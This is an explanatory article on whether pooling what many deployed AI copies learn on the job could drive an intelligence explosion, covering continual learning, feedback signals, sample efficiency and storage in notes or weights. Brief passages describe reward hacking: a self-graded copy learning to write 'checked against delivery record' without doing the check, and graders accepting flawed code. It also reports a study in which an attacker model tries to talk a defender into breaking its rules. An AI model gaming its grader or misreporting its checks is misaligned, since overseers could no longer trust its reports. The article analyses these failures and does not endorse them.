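# Pooling What Many Deployed AI Copies Learn, and Whether It Could Cause an Intelligence Explosion

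## What the scenario says and where it came from

A broad intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of fast, possibly accelerating growth in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, driven by what they learn while doing ordinary work. Because AI models are software, a company can run thousands or millions of identical copies of one model, give them different jobs and then, at least in principle, combine what they have all learned.

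In a small version of the scenario, a company puts three copies of one model to work on a Monday. One keeps the books for a building firm, another writes code for a bank, and the third helps the nurses on a hospital ward by drafting handover notes and chasing test results. All three make beginners' mistakes, and people correct them. By Friday each copy has learned things that no manual contains, such as which supplier tends to invoice twice or how the night shift likes its notes. Over the weekend the company combines those lessons into a single updated model, and the next Monday every copy can do all three jobs. The full scenario works the same way, but with several million copies spread over most of the jobs in the economy.

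In this cycle, called the deployment loop, copies work, learn, have their lessons merged and go back to work better. Writers usually contrast it with a research-only loop, in which AI does AI research and builds better AI inside the laboratory, with little outside use. If the research-only loop accelerated progress through better software alone, with computing power roughly fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

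### What a model keeps from its work

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network produces useful outputs, so what the model has learned is stored in its weights. A copy is one running instance of the model, and all copies start from the same weights.

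Training proceeds by small corrections. The network produces an output, a formula scores how wrong it was, and a procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight, how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. The list of all those rates is the gradient. It points towards more error, so the training program steps the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

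If raising a certain weight would increase the error at a rate of 2, and the step size is 0.001, the program lowers that weight by 0.002. It does the same for every other weight at once, then repeats the procedure many times on new examples. Fine-tuning is a smaller, later round of the same process that adapts a trained model to a particular task or style.

Deployment, the use of the model for real work outside the laboratory, normally involves none of this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer from a news outlet that covers AI, points out that praising a chatbot for a good answer does not change its weights. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is looking up stored text in a separate database. A model does adapt within a session, because it works from the whole conversation so far, but that adaptation ends with the session unless a program saves a note of it.

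Companies have reasons for keeping the weights fixed. According to Transformer, if every user's feedback changed the model, hostile users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably wear away its original training. The deeper obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills when it trains on something new. Since all of a network's skills share the same weights, a change that helps with one task can ruin another. Researchers first saw the effect in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large language models.

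The missing ability is continual learning, which is learning that continues after release and lasts from one session to the next. The deployment loop needs this and also pooling, which makes what one copy learned available to all the others. Pooling can happen through shared notes, shared data, or the weights themselves. It counts as merging when the lessons of many copies end up in one set of weights.

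### Copies that can share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on backpropagation helped found the field and who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, made the best-known argument that merging what copies learn gives machines an advantage over people. He came to it in his last years at Google, while looking for learning methods that would suit low-power analog chips, which, like brains, each behave slightly differently. He had long believed that artificial networks would improve as they became more like brains, but he stopped believing this in early 2023.

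In his abstract for a talk on 25 May 2023, published in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton explains how analog and digital machines differ in sharing knowledge. A network that has learned to exploit the quirks of one analog chip cannot move to another, so its knowledge is lost when the chip dies. It can pass the knowledge on only by letting a younger machine imitate its outputs, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful. Digital machines can run exactly the same model on many pieces of hardware, so the copies can look at different data and share what they learned by averaging their weight changes.

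Copies of a model can pool what they learn because their weights are identical. If one copy trains on medical records and another on contracts, each calculates a change to every weight. A given weight plays the same part in both networks, so a change calculated by one copy means the same thing in the other, and both can apply the average of the two changes. Human brains don't correspond in this way. Nobody can list the changes that a year of law school made to one brain and apply them to another, so people rely on talking, reading and practice. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes Hinton's summary from a conference in early May 2023: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it."

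Hinton also compares the bandwidth of the two channels, or how much information each can carry in a given time. In an interview excerpt in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he imagines a model with a trillion connections, whose copies exchange something like a trillion bits each time they average their changes. He estimates that people talking to one another exchange a few bytes a second, while the machines exchange gigabytes a second, about a billion times as much. At three bytes a second, one person would have to talk nonstop for about 1,300 years to pass on a trillion bits.

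That comparison measures how much data the copies can send each other, and it is a much weaker guide to how much they learn from it. A copy that reads a single page can still produce a trillion-number list of weight changes, but the list can contain no more information about the world than the page did. A good deal of what averaging transmits will be redundant or noise. Hinton's broader point still holds, because copies that read different things do end up with a model that has absorbed all of it. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton credits this kind of sharing with letting chatbots such as GPT-4 learn thousands of times more than any one person. Kalvapalle (2024) reported a question-and-answer session in which Hinton said that better sharing probably makes digital intelligence a better form of intelligence than human intelligence, and that this was what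 had worried him.

The deployment loop needs more than Hinton describes, though. Companies already routinely share learning by averaging during training, when they split the data among many copies and combine the copies' gradients after every step. Those copies update together, on data the company chose, and a formula measures how wrong each output was. The bookkeeper and the nurse's assistant work without any of this. Their weights do not change while they work, and often nobody scores the result.

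*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a March 2026 OhmyNews article by a physicist, examines whether AI copies really learn and share at once. He argues that Hinton's listeners come away thinking that chatbots in different data centres learn in real time and update one another, when in fact learning happens almost entirely while each new version is being prepared. He is right about present products. He also objects that copies on different servers never compute in exactly the same way, because of small differences in rounding, drivers and scheduling, and that one server's update might lower a weight that another's would raise. These two objections are weaker, because both problems already occur routinely when laboratories train models. Chips round differently and gradients from different batches of data disagree, but the averaged model still improves. It is harder to say whether averaging would still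 work after copies had spent weeks apart in very different jobs, and Hinton's argument does not answer that question.

### From sharing to an explosion

Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, applied the idea to AI working across the economy, rather than in the laboratory, in a blog post that June. In most of the post he argues for caution about the near term. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his show, to tidy transcripts or pick out clips, and he rated their work five out of ten. It bothered him that they didn't improve. A human editor who starts at that level notices what the audience responds to and gets better month by month, whereas the user of a model can only keep rewriting its instructions. He likens this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing written notes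 to the next pupil, who must play from the notes alone.

Patel drew two conclusions from this. He thought that if AI progress stopped that summer, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, although Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that white-collar tasks could be automated within five years even if progress stalled completely. He also thought that models would become much more valuable once they could learn on the job. Copies would spread through the economy, learn different jobs as people do and then, unlike people, "amalgamate their learnings", so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel thought such a system might quite rapidly become a functional superintelligence, even with no further progress in algorithms. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and suggested it could happen even if the research-only loop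 never took off.

Patel's condition about algorithms is that research must first produce a model that learns from experience about as well as a person does. Only then could research stop and ability keep rising. He did not claim that the models of 2025 would get there through wider use, and his estimate for a stall implies the opposite. He put even odds on that kind of learning, for any white-collar job, by 2032, which some of his readers thought too late. One of them, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that continual learning might arrive in a cruder form, as an extra fine-tuning run every week and eventually every day, on data that included more and more real work. The weekend update in the example above is an instance of this cruder form.

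In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Patel put the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever had already suggested that an AI could learn through deployment. He thought the usual goal of artificial general intelligence, a system that can do whatever a person can, overshoots, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. A superintelligence might therefore be deployed like a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows little, and then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel then described two ways such a learner might become superhuman. It might become so good at machine-learning research that it improved its own algorithm, or its instances might learn every job in the economy and merge what they knew, without the software improving itself.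 He asked whether Sutskever expected an intelligence explosion from broad deployment.

Sutskever answered that rapid economic growth was likely, because employers would have strong reasons to take on a worker who learns fast, unless regulation stopped them. He thought the pace was hard to predict because the world is very big and its parts move at different speeds, and he expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. He did not say whether the model's own ability would accelerate. That is a slightly different question, because output can grow quickly without the model improving if companies run more copies of it.

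Later in the conversation, Sutskever doubted that one model would hold every skill. He expected competition to produce specialists, with one company excellent at litigation and others at other kinds of complicated work, because a rival would not want to spend the same computing power and experience relearning what another had learned. Patel objected that the first company to have a human-like learner could assign an instance to each job. Sutskever granted that the argument was valid but said he had a strong intuition that this would not happen. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a human, and becomes superhuman as a result, would arrive in five to twenty years.

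A month later, Patel was more specific about the mechanism but expected less dramatic consequences. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls continual learning the main driver of improvement beyond human-level AI. He passes on a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents do jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model. That model would absorb the lessons in batches through distillation, in which one model trains on what others produce. But Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually over another five to ten years. He expects competitors to copy each partial success, which would stop the first company to make progress from gaining a runaway lead. He also expects each additional copy to learn less that is new.

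### Breadth, speed and acceleration

The phrase "intelligence explosion" covers several claims that need separate evidence. The modest claim is that a single model will gain breadth, meaning very many skills. If copies can learn on the job and merging works, breadth follows almost by definition, and present models already have breadth of knowledge. Transformer estimates that they may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined, and says that one continually learning model could in theory learn every job in the digital world. Breadth of skill could still take decades to arrive. A model that had it might be no better at any one trade than a good practitioner, although it could do work that needs two trades at once, such as noticing from a hospital's accounts that a ward is running out of a supply.

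The further claim that the rise would be fast rests on learning in parallel. If a job takes six months to learn, one person who learned 500 jobs in turn would need 250 years. Five hundred copies, each learning one job, would need six months plus the time it takes to merge the results. That holds only if a copy learns about as much from a given amount of experience as a person does (its sample efficiency) and if the computing power is affordable. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the second point in a reply to Patel's June post, saying that the rise might not be so rapid if efficient learning turns out to need a great deal of computation.

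Greenblatt backed this with a rough calculation. He estimates that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and that the training runs then expected soon would use 10²⁷, which is over 3,000 lifetimes' worth. A machine that learned as well as the best humans, using no more computation than a brain, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once with computing power that already exists. He concludes that machines will either learn less from each experience than people do or use more computation to learn as much. The estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain, but a tenfold error in either direction would not change the conclusion.

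Acceleration is the claim that gains speed up further gains, and strictly speaking only this makes an explosion. Suppose a model masters 20 new jobs a month. At that rate it would cover 600 jobs in 30 months. If each month's progress were instead a fifth larger than the last, because a more skilled model learns faster or because better copies find more employers and so gather more experience, the same 600 jobs would take about eleven months. Even then, progress would stop when the jobs ran out, unless the model went on to surpass the people it learned from. Pooling human skills gives no particular reason to expect that, but learning from results might, since the model could draw on the experience of a million careers.

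Patel's June argument is about breadth and speed. It doesn't show that one round of learning makes the next one faster, and the diminishing returns he had come to expect by December would work against that.

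## Getting usable lessons from the work the copies do

Before a model can learn from a copy's work, a company has to get a record of what the copy did, find out whether the work went well, identify which actions mattered, and turn those findings into a signal that a training program can use.

Suppose a copy handles supplier invoices for a building firm and receives one for £4,180 of timber. It reads the invoice, looks up the order, chooses an account code and schedules the payment, taking about thirty actions in all. A log records every document it opened and every entry it made. The first feedback comes the next morning, when a clerk changes the account code from "repairs" to "materials". The second comes five weeks later, when the supplier's statement shows that the firm has paid for the same timber twice because the supplier sent two invoices with different numbers.

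The account code error is easy to trace because the clerk changed a single entry. The double payment is harder to trace because none of the thirty actions looks wrong. The copy compared the invoice number with earlier ones but never compared the delivery notes, and to discover that, a person or a model has to read the log alongside the supplier's statement. The company can turn the clerk's change into a worked example that pairs this invoice with the right code. It can use the double payment to give the whole job a low score, or to create practice invoices, some of which repeat an old delivery under a new number.

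### Access to the record

Public text is a poor substitute for a log like this one. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most jobs the internet has descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of anyone doing the work. Code is the exception, because a program posted online is the work itself, and he thinks this partly explains why models have improved faster at programming than at other jobs. He compares training a model on writing about a job to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks better sample efficiency cannot help where there is no relevant data, and that most of the missing data will appear only when models go to work across the economy. His claim that there is no data is too strong for invoices, since firms have years of ledgers, but those ledgers are kept inside the firms, along with the logs of any copies that work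 there.

AI companies mostly promise not to train their models on the work that copies do for business customers. OpenAI states in its enterprise privacy commitments, updated in January 2026, that it does not train on business customers' data by default, and that a custom model is for that customer's use alone. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the promise covers both customers' inputs and the models' outputs, and it applies to ChatGPT Enterprise and to the interface through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rule for commercial customers does not include the phrase "by default". Under a version captured in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services".

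Individuals get less protection. Under the consumer terms that ConductAtlas lists as updated in May 2026, Claude users can opt out of training, but Anthropic still trains on anything they submit as feedback and on material flagged for safety review. A freelance bookkeeper's chats could therefore be used to train the next model even though the building firm's log could not.

Firms have a simple reason to insist on such terms. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that many companies' advantage over their rivals lies in their data. If a firm lets an AI company train a shared model on that data, its competitors can hire the same model. The building firm's log, for example, shows the discounts it gets on timber and which subcontractors it trusts. Forethought thinks that promising never to train on customers' data is currently the winning way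 to sell AI to businesses.

Forethought proposes two deals that might persuade firms to share their data. In one, the AI company buys the data for more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps paying in its own shares. It could afford this because a model trained on the data might create far more value across the economy than the firm could alone. This extra value is much smaller today, which would explain why few firms sell. Some owners might still refuse because they want to run their own business or hold out for a better price.

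The other deal is exclusive tuning, in which the AI company trains a model on the firm's data for that firm's use alone. Forethought finds this deal more convincing, but concedes that learning will be slower than if many firms pooled their data. It could be much slower for rare events. If 500 building firms each meet a particular invoice fraud once a year, a pooled model can train on 500 cases a year, while each private model can train on only one. Exclusive tuning also removes the merging step that the broad intelligence explosion depends on. The economy would then contain many separate specialist AIs, which is roughly what Sutskever expects for other reasons. A firm might agree to share a general rule, such as "compare delivery notes as well as invoice numbers", while keeping its prices private, but someone would have to check that the rule revealed nothing confidential.

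Both deals could fail because firms distrust the AI company, staff resist being replaced, or the law restricts the use of customer data. Forethought expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, since firms that hold out would struggle against rivals that use AI. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. If everyone cooperated, a thousand people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras, producing about 300 years of experience in four months. Skills specific to one position would take longer to learn, since the AI would have to shadow the one person who has them. These estimates assume that AI research has already produced a model that learns from experience as efficiently as a person, so they give little guidance on a deployment loop that starts with today's models.

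### Finding out whether the work went well

The most detailed signal is a demonstration, a record of a skilled person doing the job, because the model can learn to reproduce every step. Laboratories already buy demonstrations on a large scale. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes companies that hire people to turn old documents into polished Word files or to draft realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who also write marking schemes and explain their reasoning, and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year. A deployed copy can get demonstrations more cheaply by watching the clerk handle invoices that the copy finds difficult. These demonstrations become rarer as copies take over the clerk's work, and they teach the copy little that the clerk doesn't know.

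People constantly correct AI as part of their normal work, as the clerk did by changing the account code, and models use those corrections within a session. Patel found that when he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions became good after he rewrote one and explained what was wrong. A company could save such corrections before the session ends and train on them, but it would have to allow for mistakes nobody notices. If the clerk is on holiday, for example, a wrong code stays in the ledger and looks like a right one. Some corrections will also be mistaken or malicious, which is a problem for whoever checks the updated model.

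Outcome rewards use the result of the whole job. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and the training program makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Much recent AI progress in programming and mathematics has come from using this method on tasks that a computer can check. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a later essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that tasks must also be what he calls grindable, meaning a laboratory can run many attempts from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to identical copies of a program, but they can't all try the same checkout on Amazon's website because Amazon would block them, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why models have been slower to learn to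 operate ordinary software than to write code.

Laboratories can get round that by building imitation websites, but Patel sees no such remedy for starting a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. The result takes months or years to arrive, and nobody can run the election again with one speech changed. Even the building firm's five-week delay causes trouble, because at 60 invoices a day the copy would handle about 1,500 more before the first double payment came to light. By then the company might have updated the weights, in which case the log would come from a model no longer in use. Other things will have changed too, such as the supplier's billing software or the clerk's habits, and any of them might be the cause of a rise in errors.

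A company could avoid the wait by scoring something that shows up sooner, such as whether anyone reverses a payment within a week. The copy would then be trained to improve that early sign, which may not match the result that matters. A copy that paid every invoice without question would have very few reversals in the first week and no complaints from suppliers. Reed's title refers to this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

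Patel suggests a way to learn from long jobs without scoring each step. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside a person for a week and then get a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the company would train the model on what the AI learned during the session. It could use on-policy self-distillation, in which the same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher has the week's session in its context. The student attempts a task, and training moves its predictions, word by word, towards the teacher's. This provides much more feedback than a single score, and the model doesn't have to memorise the transcript. But the teacher can only pass on what it has understood. If the copy spent the week believing that different invoice numbers always mean different deliveries, the student will learn that mistake too, and a thumbs up for the whole week won't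 reveal it.

The copy could also judge its own work. Greenblatt, replying to Patel in 2025, guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. He saw no reason why reinforcement learning could not use both. Patel had objected that his video editors never needed a custom practice environment for each part of their work. Greenblatt answered that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcasting tasks, but that nobody had yet made this into an easy-to-use product.

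According to Greenblatt, present models lack sample efficiency and self-checking that stays reliable when training pushes against it. Suppose the copy grades its own invoices, and the training program reinforces whatever earns a high grade. If a note reading "checked against delivery record" raises the grade, the copy will learn to write the note whether or not it did the check. Separate graders have the same weakness. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real projects. Greenblatt regards the shortcomings in sample efficiency and self-checking as differences of degree, and believes they are shrinking.

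### What a single result can teach

A pass-or-fail result carries little information, and information theory gives the exact limit. If a copy has a probability p of passing, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail verdict gives the most information, one bit on average, when a pass and a fail are equally likely, and less as the result becomes more predictable. A copy that handles 99 per cent of invoices correctly gets about 0.08 bits from each verdict, so it needs about twelve verdicts to collect one bit. The same is true of a copy that fails 99 per cent of the time.

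A correction can carry much more information than a right-or-wrong mark. If the firm has 200 equally likely account codes, the clerk supplies about 7.6 bits by entering the right one. Marking the copy's code as wrong would rule out only one of the 200. When the copy's code is right, marking it correct identifies the code just as fully as entering it would.

The limit also explains why it is hard to work out which action mattered. If any one of thirty actions might have caused a failure, singling it out takes at least five pass-or-fail results, since four can distinguish only sixteen possibilities. Five are enough only if each one rules out about half the remaining actions, which requires carefully varied repeats. Laboratories get something similar through a widely used method called GRPO, in which a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task, Patel writes in the Dwarkesh Podcast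 essay, and the training program compares the good attempts with the bad ones. The building firm can't make this comparison because it pays each invoice only once.

But the limit of one bit applies only to the verdict. The firm also gets back the supplier's statement, which shows which delivery the firm paid for twice. A model that can read the statement and the log together might find its mistake from a single case, as the clerk would. Having many copies also helps, because a company can collect thousands of verdicts in the time one copy takes to get a few.

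### How much experience a model needs

In the same June 2026 essay, Dwarkesh Podcast host Patel estimates that people are close to a million times more sample-efficient than models. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while the largest models train on somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions. The ratio is therefore 50,000 at ten trillion tokens and a million at 200 trillion, so his million-fold figure fits the upper part of his range. He also notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if all sixteen previous years count as training, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

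Critics reply that people do not start from nothing. One contributor to the forum LessWrong, writing partly against the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that a learner driver is fine-tuning a brain that has already trained for nearly two decades, on top of what evolution built in. The contributor cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like what they were. People took under two minutes to finish the original and over twenty to finish the altered version. Dubey and colleagues also tested a curiosity-driven learning program on a similar game. Removing most of these cues hardly affected its performance, since it had started without any knowledge of what such objects do.

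Patel answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes and the largest models take up terabytes, so evolution cannot have passed down anything like a trained network. More probably, it found a good way of learning. He also points out that models remain inefficient learners after their basic training. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, he writes, but a trained model still needs an enormous amount of expert material for each skill. This second point matters more for the deployment loop, because copies start work with their basic training done, and what matters then is how much experience they need to learn the next skill.

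The same two sides disagree about sensory data. A child takes in images, sounds and touch along with words, and the LessWrong contributor estimates that all this data together may match or exceed what the largest models train on. Patel and Byrnes both object that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, although vision supplies most of the brain's sensory data.

Another reply is that in-context learning, or adaptation within a session, is the fairer comparison. An anonymous commenter in a Hacker News thread on Patel's essay made this point in June 2026, and the LessWrong contributor gives examples. A leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the manual once, and follow a project's conventions by the end of a session. On this measure, models look much closer to people. Patel accepts in his later Dwarkesh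 Podcast essay that learning within a session has clearly improved, but he objects that a company loses most of the efficiency when it tries to move the lesson into the weights. He says the products that already update themselves from use have had to learn the same thing from millions of users. Cursor, a code editor, trains its autocomplete on which suggestions programmers accept, from over 400 million requests a day. A human colleague could learn plenty from a week of working with one person, but a week of one person's use is too little to retrain a model in this way.

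The size of the network may explain some of the gap, since larger models need less data to reach a given level. The LessWrong contributor notes that the human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps fifteen times as many connections as one of the largest current models is rumoured to have. Patel argues that size cannot explain much, using a formula from the 2022 Chinchilla study of how a language model's prediction error falls as it grows:

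error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. In the study, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. If a laboratory has divided its computing power between size and data in the best way, the size term is about 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total. Because the data term changes slowly with D, the model could reach the same error with about 8.5 times less data (1.82 raised to the power 1/0.28). Patel rounds this to a ten-fold reduction, which is far short of a million-fold. The calculation assumes that prediction error on text is a good measure of learning, but a small fall in that error might let a model learn a job much faster.

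Models might make up for scarce experience by practising in simulation. The LessWrong contributor describes EfficientZero V2, a system that averaged better than the human baseline on a set of Atari games after about two hours of real play on each, because it learned a model of the game and planned inside it. The contributor expects most future gains to come from using more computing for each real experience in this way. Byrnes thinks comparisons between brains and machines should count imagined practice, but he agrees that it is useful when computing power is plentiful and data is limited. A company running a deployment loop is in that position, and its copies could practise on thousands of invented invoices for each real one. Patel calls this idea dreaming and regards it as speculative, because the world is so much harder to simulate than a game.

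Greenblatt thinks the gap is one of degree, so he expects companies to reach very high performance without closing it, by building many practice environments, using a lot of computation where feedback is scarce, and training once for use in many places. He also expects AI research to be fully automatic before any model learns on the job as efficiently as the best people. Patel now thinks people are on a different curve altogether, and he is unsure whether models have become much more sample-efficient in training over the last few years. Forethought is also unsure about this, but thinks better in-context learning, synthetic data or new methods would probably bring models level with people during a software intelligence explosion. If so, the efficient learner in the deployment loop would come from the research-only loop.

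### Learning from single attempts

In *CLaaS* (short for "continual learning as a service"), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn from work that it does only once. A user's software connects to the model through an ordinary chat interface, and the system saves each conversation, with a score, in a store called a replay buffer. A separate program keeps drawing random batches from the buffer and using them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen model. The system loads each new version of the adapter into the running model, so the model improves while people are using it.

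The buffer lets the program learn from each conversation many times. Because an old conversation shows what an earlier version of the model did, the program calculates a ratio to correct for the difference. It divides the probability that the present model would give the same reply by the probability that the earlier one would. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.25. The program multiplies the ratio by an estimate of how much better the attempt went than expected, and it caps the ratio's influence so that an outdated record cannot change the weights too much. It also discards records after a set number of updates.

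Fallah and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, a set of complicated rules to follow. A second model, the attacker, tried over several turns to talk this defender into breaking them, and adapted as the defender improved. The attacker cut the untrained defender's success rate from 54.3 to 27.2 per cent. They then ran the defender through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, saving a version after each group. They compared three training methods against in-context learning, in which the model was given examples from earlier scenarios, and averaged the results over nine trials.

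| Method | Success on groups not yet seen (%) | Success lost on earlier groups (points) | Final success on all groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2 |
| In-context learning | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO learn from a numerical score, while SDPO, a form of self-distillation, uses written feedback. SDPO's lead is what one would expect if a single score carries very little information. Records also stayed useful for 50 updates with SDPO, compared with 25 for the others. When Fallah and colleagues kept records for 50 updates with REINFORCE++, training became unstable.

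The final column overstates what the trained models learned, because it includes scenarios they had trained on. The first column is a better guide. After 20 to 80 conversations, the SDPO version succeeded on unseen scenarios more than twice as often as the version that relied on in-context learning. That is very little experience for such a gain, though the model was learning to follow rules it could already follow about half the time, which is easier than learning a new job. Fallah and colleagues claim three times the final success of in-context learning, but in-context learning was a weak baseline in this test, doing slightly worse than no adaptation.

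CLaaS also had an advantage over the building firm because a program checked every conversation against the rules and scored it. Feedback therefore didn't depend on a supplier's statement arriving five weeks later or on a clerk noticing a mistake. Fallah and colleagues want later versions to get their signals from the environment and from other language models acting as judges, which would bring back the difficulty of reliable self-checking.

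## Storing the lessons in notes or in weights

CLaaS kept what its model learned in an adapter, but a company can also store lessons elsewhere. Suppose the building firm's copy works out that it paid twice for the timber because it never compared the delivery notes. The copy could keep that lesson in its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. It could write the lesson to an external memory, a store of notes that copies search when needed, or to a skill file, a set of instructions that copies load for a particular kind of job. Or the company could train the lesson into an adapter or the model's main weights.

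| Where the lesson goes | What it can hold | What it costs | How long it lasts | How another copy gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Text, up to the window's limit | No training, but the model processes the text whenever it uses it | Until the session ends | Someone pastes the text in |
| External memory or skill file | Almost any amount of text, though a copy reads only a little at a time | Writing and searching | Until someone edits or deletes it | It reads the same store, even if it is a different model |
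| Adapter | Habits and skills as well as facts, in limited amounts | A small training run | Until the company replaces it | It loads the file, if it has the same base weights |
| Main weights | Whatever training can teach | A large training run and a risk to older skills | Until later training overwrites it | It loads the whole new model |

The context window is the quickest place to put a lesson, but it gets expensive as lessons accumulate. A thousand lessons of 200 tokens each take up 200,000 tokens, so a copy that reread them all for each of 60 invoices a day would process 12 million tokens of lessons a day. Once the window is full, a program has to drop or summarise some of the text, and summaries lose details. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undoes an improvement that took some effort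 to find, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it.

An external memory avoids most of this overhead, since a copy reads only the few notes that its search finds. The main weakness is that a copy may not know to search for a note it needs. For example, a copy that doesn't suspect an invoice is a duplicate has no reason to look for advice about duplicates.

An adapter needs no searching, because the lesson becomes part of the calculation that the model does on every input. Suppose one layer of a network has a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all. LoRA, the best-known kind of adapter, leaves W alone and trains two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A with 32 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then replaces W with

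W + B × A

B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6 per cent as many as W. Their small size makes them easy to store and send, but it also limits how much they can change the model. The company can undo the lesson by removing them. A model with different base weights can't use them at all, and it is hard to combine adapters from copies that learned different jobs. Training the main weights avoids the adapters' size limit, but it is the hardest change to undo, and running a separate full set of weights for each customer is expensive.

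### Whether text can carry a skill

Copies already pool what they learn when they share notes. If the bookkeeping copy writes its rule about delivery notes to a store that 500 other copies search, all 500 can use the rule within minutes, without anyone merging weights. If copies could record everything they learn in notes, the deployment loop would not need merging.

Patel thinks some skills can't be passed on through notes alone. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he extends his saxophone example to an endless line of beginners and claims that no text they could write together would let the next one play well on the first try. He thinks the experience eventually has to go into the brain, and he expects that many skills AI will need at work will likewise have to go into the weights.

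The example is convincing for beginners, who can't yet control their breath and fingers. But a professional filling in for a colleague could learn a lot from one page on the band's tempos and the awkward solo in the second set. A model starting a job is somewhere between the two. It already knows how bookkeeping works, and the lesson about delivery notes fits into a sentence. But an experienced clerk's sense that an invoice looks odd might take thousands of examples to acquire, and the clerk might not be able to write it down.

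Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel's 2025 post with *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He objects to the aim of making language models more like people, and compares it to trying to build a bird when the industry is turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. He thinks language models will learn continually, though not the way people do. He argues that companies only need to keep scaling up their systems, and that better use of context will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

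Lambert's evidence is mostly his own experience. He found that ChatGPT's memory feature had become far better, and he expected such features to start to seem magical within 18 months, once more powerful models were using them. He also argues that AI can be valuable without replacing workers outright. Even if so, this doesn't help the scenario, because the deployment loop needs copies that can take over a large part of a job. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a more limited case, that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

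To win the argument, Patel would have to point to a skill that a model can learn by training on some experience but not by reading notes about it, however good the notes and however able the reader. Lambert would have to show that fresh copies with notes keep improving at a job for months, at roughly the pace of a person, without levelling off as the notes pile up. Both tests would have to use new tasks, because a model given an old task again may just be looking up the answer.

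### Rules for cases that come back

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much notes alone can help. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the shared memory system they tested. They used 97 customer-service tasks. In each, an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a job in many steps) works for a bank and talks to a customer played by another model. The agent has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. It passes only if the bank's database ends up in the right state, and the best models pass about a quarter of the time.

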